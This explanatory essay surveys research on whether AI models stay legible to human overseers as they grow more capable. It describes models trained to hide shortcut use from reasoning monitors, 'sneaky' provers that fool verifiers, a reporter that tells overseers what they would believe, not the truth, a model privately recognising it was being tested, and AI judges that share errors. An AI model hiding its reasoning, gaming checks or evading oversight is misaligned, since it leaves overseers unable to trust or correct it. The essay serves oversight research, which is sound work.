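Penalising a model for mentioning a shortcut can teach it to use the shortcut without mentioning it. Suppose an honest attempt at a task succeeds 30% of the time and earns 1 point when it does, for an average of 0.3. A shortcut always earns 1 point, but the model loses 0.5 if its reasoning mentions the shortcut. An admitted shortcut is then worth 0.5 and a silent one is worth 1. Training makes the most rewarding behaviour more likely, so it favours the silent shortcut. This requires no intention to deceive, because leaving out the mention avoids the penalty, whereas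 giving up the shortcut would reduce the average reward to 0.3.

Google also did a similar run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, and the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the decline in mentions. The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released, so the figures do not show how often Gemini 4 Argon itself conceals shortcuts. They also do not show whether a stronger model would learn to conceal more.

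Models' ability to control what their reasoning contains does not simply increase with capability. Cheng reports that Gemini models, including weaker ones, are better at this than OpenAI's, and that the older Gemini 3.1 Pro still scores higher than any current model. A model that can easily adjust its reasoning on request might also adjust it more easily under a penalty, but Google's experiment did not compare models in this way.

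This kind of training can leave a model's reasoning as readable as before. Every sentence may be true, but the text can still omit a fact that would have changed the reader's judgment.

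## Can models be trained to be both capable and legible?

If developers can make a model easier to understand without making it less accurate, then a decline in legibility comes from how they train models and is not an unavoidable result of capability. In image recognition, training on human judgments has made models more human-like and often more accurate. Training language models to write solutions that are easy to check has made them less accurate, although using a second model to rewrite the solutions may avoid this. But most of these experiments measured how closely models resemble people, or how easily someone could spot an error. Few tested whether people could recognise the features behind a decision.

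### Rewarding human-like importance maps

After finding that the importance maps of more accurate image models match people's less well, Fel and colleagues developed a training method to reverse the trend. Their "neural harmonizer" penalises a model for differences between its importance map, g, and the map φ that people produced in the ClickMe game:

loss = classification error + λ₁ · Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺‖ + λ₂ · (sum of squared weights)

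Pᵢ stands for a series of smaller, blurrier copies of each map, so the comparison covers both fine detail and overall layout. The function z rescales a map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The plus sign replaces negative values with 0, so only areas of above-average importance count. The two λs set the weight of each penalty.

For example, suppose a picture of a dog has four regions: face, body, grass and sky. People rate their importance as (6, 2, 0, 0), and the model's map is (0, 1, 3, 0). After rescaling and removing negative values, the human map becomes (1.63, 0, 0, 0) and the model's becomes (0, 0, 1.63, 0), so they differ by about 2.3. A model map of (60, 20, 0, 0) would receive no penalty, because only the relative importance of the regions matters.

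Fel and colleagues trained four networks this way. A vision transformer's agreement with people's maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy rose by 4%. Two other networks improved similarly. The fourth matched people's maps much better but gained little accuracy.

A network might learn to produce the right map without changing how it decides, but two further tests suggest that more than the map changed. In the experiment where people and networks had to spot animals in partly hidden pictures, the harmonized networks, especially the transformer, used the visible parts more like people did, although nothing in their training required this. In the other test, Linsley and colleagues (2023) harmonized six networks and found that these predicted the recorded activity of neurons in monkeys' brains significantly better than any of the 135 ordinary networks they tested.

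This is good evidence that accuracy and human-like vision can rise together, at least in networks of this size. It is weaker evidence about legibility, because in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, how much a model relied on the regions people use did not predict how well people understood its features. Fel and colleagues did not try the method on a model as large as CLIP because of the cost, and they suspect a model that large might need more human maps.

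### Teaching models which things are alike

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, trained models on human similarity judgments instead. Collecting enough judgments from people would be expensive, so they first built a "teacher" model to imitate those judgments. They adjusted a large image-and-text model's representations to predict which picture people would choose as the odd one out and how uncertain people would be. The teacher matched 61.7% of people's choices, close to the highest possible score.

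The researchers then used the teacher to sort ImageNet photographs into broad groups. They drew sets of three photographs, two from one group and one from another, and trained other models to reproduce the teacher's similarities. A penalty kept each model's weights close to their original values. To test the results, they collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people.

| Type of choice | Models before | Models after | Agreement among people |
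|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| At the boundary of a category | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

The models could score higher than people on broad categories because the test compared each answer with the majority's choice, and individuals often disagree with the majority. Before the training, one vision transformer represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, but afterwards it represented them as similar to other animals.

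Accuracy also rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset when models had to learn new categories from one example each. It rose by up to 9.5 percentage points, and for every model, on a set of photographs that people recognise but models tend to get wrong. These gains suggest that the training changed which features the models use to decide, since matching people's similarity judgments would not by itself help a model identify a difficult photograph.

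Google DeepMind (2025) described this work as a step towards more intuitive and trustworthy AI systems. However, the experiments asked people which things are alike, not what a model had responded to. Colin and colleagues suggest that training models on odd-one-out judgments could make their features more recognisable, but they did not test any models trained this way. Muttenthaler and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could test how well people recognise the features before and after this training.

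They also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without retraining either. Both did about as well as the better vision models had before retraining, and much worse than the retrained ones. The researchers caution that perfect agreement with people may not be desirable, because human judgments contain mistakes and contradictions.

### Keeping features local, and removing fragile ones

The training objective of the vision model DINOv3 promotes local features, the kind people found easiest to recognise. Colin and colleagues consider the model an encouraging exception among foundation models because people pointed to its features more accurately than to those of the older DINOv2. People were still less accurate with DINOv3 than with a supervised model of the same size.

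DINOv3 may differ from DINOv2 in other ways that affect legibility, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of this objective. Colin and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether local features reduce capability. Local features could plausibly do so, because some scenes are easier to recognise from the whole picture than from any one part.

An adversarially trained network had the importance maps most like people's, but adversarial training lowered accuracy on both everyday photographs and tissue slides. It does so because it discourages a model from using faint patterns that help predict the answer. The harmonizer instead gives the model extra information about which parts of an image to use.

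Clearer maps also do not guarantee more human-like features. In the 2023 study by Linsley and colleagues, adversarial training did not make networks better at predicting the responses of monkey neurons, and in one such network, the units that best matched the neurons responded strongly to the background. However, Gokce and colleagues ranked an adversarially trained network first on their monkey recordings, so the evidence is mixed.

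### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Researchers have tried to make language models' written solutions easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model to solve school maths problems, rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. They made nearly twice as many errors as with less optimised solutions, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

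To counter this, the researchers trained two models together. A large "prover" writes solutions, and a much smaller "verifier" estimates whether each is correct. Ideally, the pair would meet two conditions:

- **Completeness:** the prover solves every problem correctly, and the verifier accepts every solution.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

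In each round, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then plays either a "helpful" role, in which it is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, or a "sneaky" role, in which it is rewarded for incorrect solutions that do. The verifier trains on the sneaky solutions in the next round, so the same trick stops working.

In one problem, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya. Aliya is 3, so the father is 45. A sneaky solution from the first round gives 5 times 9 as 36. One from the third round multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 to get Shawna's age, and arrives at 75 for the father. The second mistake is harder to notice because all the arithmetic is correct.

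By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as the starting model's, and the prover was much more accurate than before. Its accuracy rose only about half as much as that of a model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a "legibility tax".

The result is encouraging because people benefited even though no human judged clarity during training. When the researchers rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answers were correct, the verifier became harder to fool but people's judgments did not significantly improve. The researchers warn that this second test with people had design flaws. Still, it suggests that a better score from a model that checks solutions is not enough to show that people can check them too.

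The method also depended on the difference in size between the two models. It worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training computation. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. With equal computation, the prover performed well but its solutions were also hard to follow. The researchers suspect a verifier can be too weak to check the work, though they did not tune the settings for every size.

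Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family without extensive post-training, and tested them only on school maths problems with known answers. Their definition of legibility also differs from the one used for decision features. It covers whether someone can tell if a solution is correct, but not how the model reached it. That may be enough for a maths proof, which people can check without knowing where it came from. It would be less useful for a decision about a job applicant, where the model's real reason matters and there may be no correct answer to check against.

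### Separating the solution from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a second model could turn the first model's reasoning into a clear proof, which would avoid putting pressure on the reasoning itself. They feared that such pressure might teach a model to hide its intentions. It can backfire in practice, since Google accidentally penalised a model's reasoning and this made unmentioned shortcuts more common.

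Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried the idea with Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained one copy to solve maths problems, then trained another to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The original solutions were right 57.0% of the time, and the rewritten ones 56.9%. A single model trained in the ordinary prover-verifier game was right 22.3% of the time.

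The comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because the ordinary game had worked much better for Kirchner and colleagues. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their single model might have done better if it had been able to reason before writing its proof. They did not test the rewritten solutions on people.

Kim and Lee call a rewritten solution "faithful" if it gives the same answer as the original, which happened 99.8% of the time. A faithful solution in this sense may not report what led the solver to its answer. If the solver guessed correctly from a shortcut, the second model could write a valid proof that never mentions the shortcut. The method may therefore make answers checkable without reducing capability, but also without revealing anything about the features behind them.

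Strong models may also write reasoning that is hard for weaker ones to use. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave small models the beginning of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often they could finish the problem. The most accurate of the 12 strong models, GPT-OSS 120B, came second to last in this test. The researchers report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and usefulness to the small models.

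However, Kimi K2 Thinking, which had the third-highest accuracy, came first, and the overall rankings of the 12 models give a correlation of only about −0.17. GPT-OSS repeats itself very little, so it may leave out steps that a weaker reader needs. If so, the problem is a writing style that developers could change.

### Building in a list of human concepts

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, makes the strongest claim that capability and legibility can rise together. Its method, described in Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), labels the training text with a fixed list of more than 33,000 human concepts. The model then has to split its final representation, h, into three parts:

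h = k + u + ε

Here k contains concepts from the list, u contains other concepts the model discovers, and ε is the remainder. The output layer only multiplies and adds, so the score for each possible next word is exactly the sum of the contributions from the three parts.

Guide Labs trained models with amounts of computation that varied a thousandfold and reports that all four of its measures of interpretability improved as computation increased. Larger models detected the listed concepts more accurately and kept them more separate from the discovered ones. More training data brought the learned concepts closer to the meanings of their human labels. The company concludes that the opacity of today's most capable systems is not inevitable.

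These measures mostly track what the training rewards, so their improvement doesn't show that people understand the model's decisions better. The company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), includes a study of how well people understand the list of concepts. But even if people understood every concept on the list, the model could still use the concepts in ways that don't match their labels.

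Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* reports that over 84% of the contribution to the company's largest model's word choices comes from the part that handles concepts. This figure may include discovered concepts as well as listed ones, and a large share does not mean that the concepts settle the choice. Suppose the model is choosing between two words:

| Word | Listed concepts | Discovered concepts | Remainder | Total |
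|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| "No" | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 6.5 |

Concepts contribute 86% of the score for "yes", but on their own they give "no" the higher score, 6.2 to 6.0, so the unexplained remainder decides the answer.

A commenter in a forum discussion, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no effect on its decisions. The concepts do feed directly into the model's output, which partly answers the objection. But a concept's activity could carry more information than its label suggests. For example, "medicine" might be active at 0.71 in one kind of text and 0.73 in another. A person would read both as "medicine", but the output layer could respond to the difference. Such small differences could add up across thousands of concepts.

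The best check is to change a concept and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the concept's label predicts. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) includes an independent test of this kind, which replaced Steerling-8B's concept activity with chosen values. The paper concludes that mechanistic methods cannot correct language models' errors. This counts against the idea that readable concepts alone give people control, although the test came before the company's latest results.

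Guide Labs also reports that Steerling-8B outperforms LLaMA2-7B and DeepSeek-7B on average with less training computation. Those models differ from it in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the concept list reduced its performance. All three are also far less capable than the leading models of 2026.

### Teaching people the model's concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people learn models' concepts and coin words for them, rather than make models use human concepts. This need not reduce accuracy, because the model can keep its features.

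People have to do the work of learning the new concepts. Ophthalmologists and chess grandmasters have learned some unfamiliar features, but the grandmasters still missed about half of AlphaZero's moves after their lessons. A new word would help only if people could use it correctly in new cases. They might also need new lessons for each model, since even separately trained copies of AlphaZero ended up choosing different moves.

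Another approach that leaves the model unchanged is to translate its internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe a piece of internal activity in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

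Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6, a leading commercial model, before its release. The descriptions helped reveal cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested, although the model did not say so. The researchers supported these findings with other methods.

The training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being understandable or true, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code, in which a phrase helps reconstruct the activity but means something different to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they tested. Researchers would still have to intervene on the model to find out whether a particular description identifies a decision feature.

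## What becomes of oversight that needs people to recognise a model's reasons?

If fewer of a model's decisions rest on features people can recognise, reviewers who check its reasons will miss more bad decisions or reject more sound ones. Other kinds of oversight depend less on recognition. In 2026, mathematicians accepted AI results that few of them yet understood, because they could check the results with a calculation or a computer program. Most decisions can't be checked this way. AI systems can do some of the reviewing, but leading models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

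### How much recognition each method needs

| Method | What people must recognise | What goes wrong if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing stated reasons | The reason, and whether it is a good one | They approve a reason that sounds right |
| Auditing internal features | What each feature responds to | They misname features or skip them |
| Rating outputs | Signs of a good answer | They reward errors that are hard to spot |
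| Testing behaviour | A bad result, and situations worth testing | They never try the situation in which the model fails |
| Checking results | The exact claim, and what would make it true | They accept a correct answer to the wrong question |

The methods at the top depend most on people recognising a model's reasons. They are also the easiest to misjudge, because a model's written reasoning may leave out what determined its answer, and people can feel confident about features they have misunderstood.

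Behavioural tests can expose a problem before anyone knows its cause. The pneumonia network's lower accuracy in Indiana was a warning even though nobody could say which traces of the hospital it had used. But a test covers only the situations people think to try. KataGo usually beat people at Go, so ordinary games gave little warning that it misjudged rings of stones. Overseers want to know a model's reasons because they can then predict how it will behave in situations nobody has tested.

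### The cost of a falling legible share

Suppose reviewers catch 80% of a model's bad decisions that rest on features people can recognise, and 5% of its other bad decisions. If 60% of the bad decisions rest on recognisable features, reviewers catch 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 5% = 50% of all bad decisions. If that share falls to 30%, they catch 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 5% = 27.5%.

Reviewers could respond by rejecting more decisions whose reasons look strange. However, if they cannot recognise a reason, they cannot tell whether it is good, so they will reject sound and bad decisions of this kind at the same rate. The table compares reviewers who reject 5% of decisions with unrecognisable reasons to reviewers who reject half of them. Both groups also reject 5% of sound decisions with recognisable reasons.

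| Legible share | Unrecognised reasons rejected | Bad decisions caught (of 100) | Sound decisions rejected (of 900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 50 | 45 |
| 30% | 5% | 27.5 | 45 |
| 60% | 50% | 68 | 207 |
| 30% | 50% | 59 | 328.5 |

At a legible share of 30%, the stricter reviewers catch 31.5 more bad decisions but reject 283.5 more sound ones. That is nine sound decisions for every bad one, the same ratio as among all 1,000 decisions, so choosing the extra rejections at random would work just as well on average. Strictness can also eliminate the model's advantage over people, as it did when the overseer in the four-cue example reversed every decision that went against the visible cue.

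Even if reviewers catch a smaller share of a stronger model's bad decisions, fewer may get through, because the model may make fewer of them. If a weaker model makes 100 bad decisions per 1,000 and reviewers catch half, they miss 50. If a stronger model makes 40 and reviewers catch 27.5%, they miss 29. At these catch rates, fewer bad decisions get through as long as the stronger model makes no more than about 68 per 1,000. The total harm could still rise, because people tend to give stronger models more important decisions.

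The catch rate depends on the share of bad decisions made for reasons people can recognise, which may differ from the share among all decisions. Many known bad reasons, such as grass in the background of a photo or a chest drain in an X-ray, are easy to recognise, so reviewers may catch more bad decisions than the overall share suggests. That advantage would shrink as developers removed the shortcuts they could describe.

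### What the model knows and what people would believe

Overseers might not need to follow a model's reasons if they could ask it about the facts that matter to them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it is hard to train a model to answer such questions honestly. Latent knowledge is information a model has that its ordinary output does not reveal.

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a sequence of actions. The system chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The video would look fine, but the predictor must have represented the tampering somehow, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show.

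Developers could therefore add a "reporter", a part that uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on simple cases in which people know the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- **Direct translator:** it works out what the predictor's internal activity implies about the diamond and reports that.
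- **Human simulator:** it works out what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the video, and reports that.

Suppose people label 1,000 simple videos without a mistake. Both reporters then answer every question correctly, so training favours neither. If something fools people into mislabelling five videos, the translator disagrees with five labels and the simulator with none, so training favours the simulator. The difference becomes dangerous when a complicated plan fools the camera, because the translator would report that the diamond is gone, while the simulator would report that it is safe.

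The translator also has to connect two ontologies, the set of concepts the model uses to represent the world and the set people use. The predictor might record what is at every point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". That translation is easy, because a program can find the diamond's position and check which description fits. It would be much harder if the predictor used concepts with no simple relation to human ones. Christiano and colleagues call the task of connecting the two ontologies "ontology identification" and treat it as a crucial part of the problem.

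A decline in legibility could also make this problem worse. As a model's concepts became less familiar, translating them into human terms would probably get more complicated, while simulating people would stay about as hard as before. If training favours simple functions, it would then become more likely to produce the simulator.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that whether more advanced models use concepts people don't recognise will depend on the subject. A model may have no better way to recognise a dog than the features people use, but it could invent new concepts in physics or mathematics, where people often replace their own. The essay suggests that alien concepts would be a bigger problem for people inspecting a model by hand than for automated methods such as a reporter. But a reporter that had worked might fail if the model suddenly developed new concepts.

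### Replies to the problem

One response is to look for the truth inside the model instead of training it to answer. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained language models to give correct answers when a prompt contained the name Alice and systematically wrong ones when it contained Bob. Bob's arithmetic, for example, added one to the first digit of the correct sum, so 23 + 41 = 74 counted as true. The researchers trained probes on the models' activations for Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest.

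The best type of probe closed 75% of the gap between Bob's wrong answers and the truth, or 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions. Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that learned the model's normal activity on Alice's easy questions and flagged departures from it. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of 0.95, although its training data contained no wrong answers. People can use such a detector to learn when to distrust an answer without having to recognise any feature.

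These models had at most 12 billion parameters, and people already knew the answers to the questions. Bob's errors also followed simple rules. A more capable model might represent what people would believe, which matches the truth on every question people can label correctly. A probe trained on those questions could learn to detect this belief instead of the truth, just as the reporter could.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training method that relies only on feedback about a model's behaviour can guarantee an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. A model that gives the answers its evaluators would rate as true can behave in training exactly like one that reports its beliefs. The two differ only in later cases where the evaluators would be wrong.

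People can be in this position even when they have the same data as the model. In one of the paper's examples, a drone uses laser measurements to judge the shape and distance of objects. It sends the same measurements to its operator, who cannot interpret them.

The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it does not show that dishonest models are likely. It also does not cover methods that examine a model's internal activity, such as probes. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model with evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking it to answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. This method cannot guarantee honesty if it uses only feedback on answers, but it might still make honest answers more common.

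### AI overseers that share mistakes

People could also use AI systems to recognise a model's reasons, as these systems already describe features and judge other models' answers. A second model is most useful if it catches the first one's mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' mistakes differ enough for this. Their measure of similarity is much like error consistency, but also accounts for whether two models chose the same wrong answer.

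The researchers divided 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Since models in a group were about equally accurate, the ceiling that distorted comparisons between people and image models should matter much less here. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

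The AI judges also tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 across nine judges. One judge, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). The correlation weakened but did not disappear when Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. They acknowledge that it is only a correlation, and that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

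Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same problem in newer models. They asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of ρ = 0.56. The researchers convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

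Suppose one judge oversees another, and each is wrong 8% of the time. If their errors were independent, the overseer would be right about 92% of the cases the other judge got wrong. With a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, both are wrong on about 4.8% of all cases, so the overseer corrects only about 40% of the other judge's errors.

Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference answers, which would make every good judge appear wrong. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong, two otherwise independent judges who each scored 92% would have an error correlation of about 0.3. That could explain part of the result, but not all of it unless considerably more of the reference answers were wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also finds correlated errors between two different kinds of AI judge, even in each company's more expensive models.

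Adding weaker judges is only a partial solution. Hossain and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.07) between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones made it equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9, but raised the accuracy of its majority vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of three leading models reached 93.3%.

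Like the stricter human reviewers, a weaker AI overseer may also reject a stronger model's correct answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that AI judges underestimated the accuracy of models stronger than themselves and overestimated that of weaker ones.

### Checking without understanding

Anyone can check some results directly, without needing to recognise the model's reasons. The Jacobian conjecture held, roughly, that if a function built from polynomials never sends two nearby points to the same place, it never sends any two points to the same place. In 2026, the AI model Fable helped show that this is false in three dimensions. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes out a function that sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0).

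Part of the check is simple arithmetic. The last coordinate of F is 2z₁ − 3z₁²z₂ − z₁³z₃. At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2) this is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, as it should be. The other coordinates are also easy to calculate. F keeps nearby points apart because its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, which takes a little more algebra to show.

The check shows that the counterexample is correct but does not explain why such a function exists. Tao points out that the determinant could have had up to 1,329 non-constant terms, all of which vanish, although a typical function of this kind has only 120 adjustable coefficients. He compares this to a "massive miracle". Other people later explained the example geometrically, and Tao rewrote the explanation so that fewer steps seemed miraculous.

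A computer can check longer proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis was that the time needed to decide whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true, a problem called 3-SAT, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The proof came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

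Two days later, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he had not verified the proof but considered it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted simpler follow-up proofs that did not reach the best possible bounds, and Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's for understanding the result. A month later, Cook (2026) reported another simpler proof in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

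As with the grandmasters' lessons from AlphaZero, people learned something after a machine had found it. But the mathematicians did not need to recognise how the model had found the proof. They could replace its argument with one they preferred, because the truth of a theorem does not depend on who proved it or how.

Even before AI, people could check an argument without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls working through a difficult handwritten proof as a student in 1985. He checked every step, but when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he had none. He says he didn't really understand the result until years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

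### Why most decisions lack such a check

When Lean, a program that checks proofs, accepts a proof, people still have to recognise what has been proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The code does not exclude zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a solution and the statement is false. An expert would quickly notice this, but other statements are much longer. The formal statement of one famous theorem about symmetry depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully.

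A successful check can also cover less than people assume. OpenAI published Lean code with 290 papers in October 2026, and in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could have wrongly concluded that the main theorem had been checked.

Exact statements are even harder to write outside mathematics. Fortnow shows in Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) that even an obvious fact about how quickly a computer can combine a few strings of digits is very complicated to formalise. Nobody has a comparably exact definition of a fair criminal sentence, a good teacher or a safe business plan.

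Many decisions also have consequences that nobody can observe in time. A bank finds out whether an approved borrower repays a loan, but never learns whether a rejected applicant would have. A hospital can confirm cancer with a biopsy, but usually takes one only from patients whose scans look suspicious. When a model makes these decisions, they determine which of its mistakes people can discover. When a plan's failure would be catastrophic, waiting for the result defeats the purpose of oversight.

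Some tasks fall between these cases and mathematics because people can check the results only in part. Programmers can run tests on software, and engineers can simulate a bridge. These checks reduce the need to follow a model's reasons, but they cover only the conditions someone included. A program can pass every test and still contain a security flaw that nobody tested for.

### Can interpretability be a safeguard?

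The alternative to checking results is to make the inside of a model easier to understand. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues for this because developers cannot rely on a model's behaviour to rule out deception, which a deceptive model would hide. He wants a test, similar to an MRI scan, that would detect a wide range of problems before release, such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Anthropic's goal at the time was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

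As evidence, Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task. Several other teams tried to find the fault, and more than one succeeded. Some of them productively used interpretability tools. He also admits that much remains to be done, since researchers had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

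AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model from its individual parts, will probably fail. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation people can hold in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, which is at least a billion times smaller. If a description that short could capture what a model does, the article argues, developers could probably have built a far smaller model.

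Any summary would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The article adds that the method has a poor record. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months studying how a model with 70 billion parameters did one task, and their explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. DeepMind later gave sparse autoencoders lower priority, after the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

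A model's size is a convincing reason to doubt that the whole model can be summarised, but an overseer often needs to explain only one decision. That decision may have a short explanation even if the model is enormous, just as directions from a station to a hotel contain far less information than a street map of London. But there may be no short explanation if hundreds of weak cues contributed and no small group of them determined the answer.

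An audit can also be useful without explaining everything. The teams in Amodei's exercise had to find one fault, and Mallen and colleagues' detector only had to flag that something was unusual. AI Frontiers favours looking for patterns across many neurons, such as one associated with honesty, and strengthening or suppressing them. This avoids having to name every feature, but someone still has to decide which patterns to look for and check that each one matches its label.

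The two sides therefore disagree more about how much detail people can use than about whether to look inside models. Researchers could help settle this by repeating the exercises with planted faults on increasingly capable models and including faults triggered by features that people cannot recognise. If auditors kept finding those faults as models improved, that would support Amodei's hopes for a scan. If they found only the faults with familiar triggers, a model could pass the scan and still have the problems that people are least able to notice in other ways.
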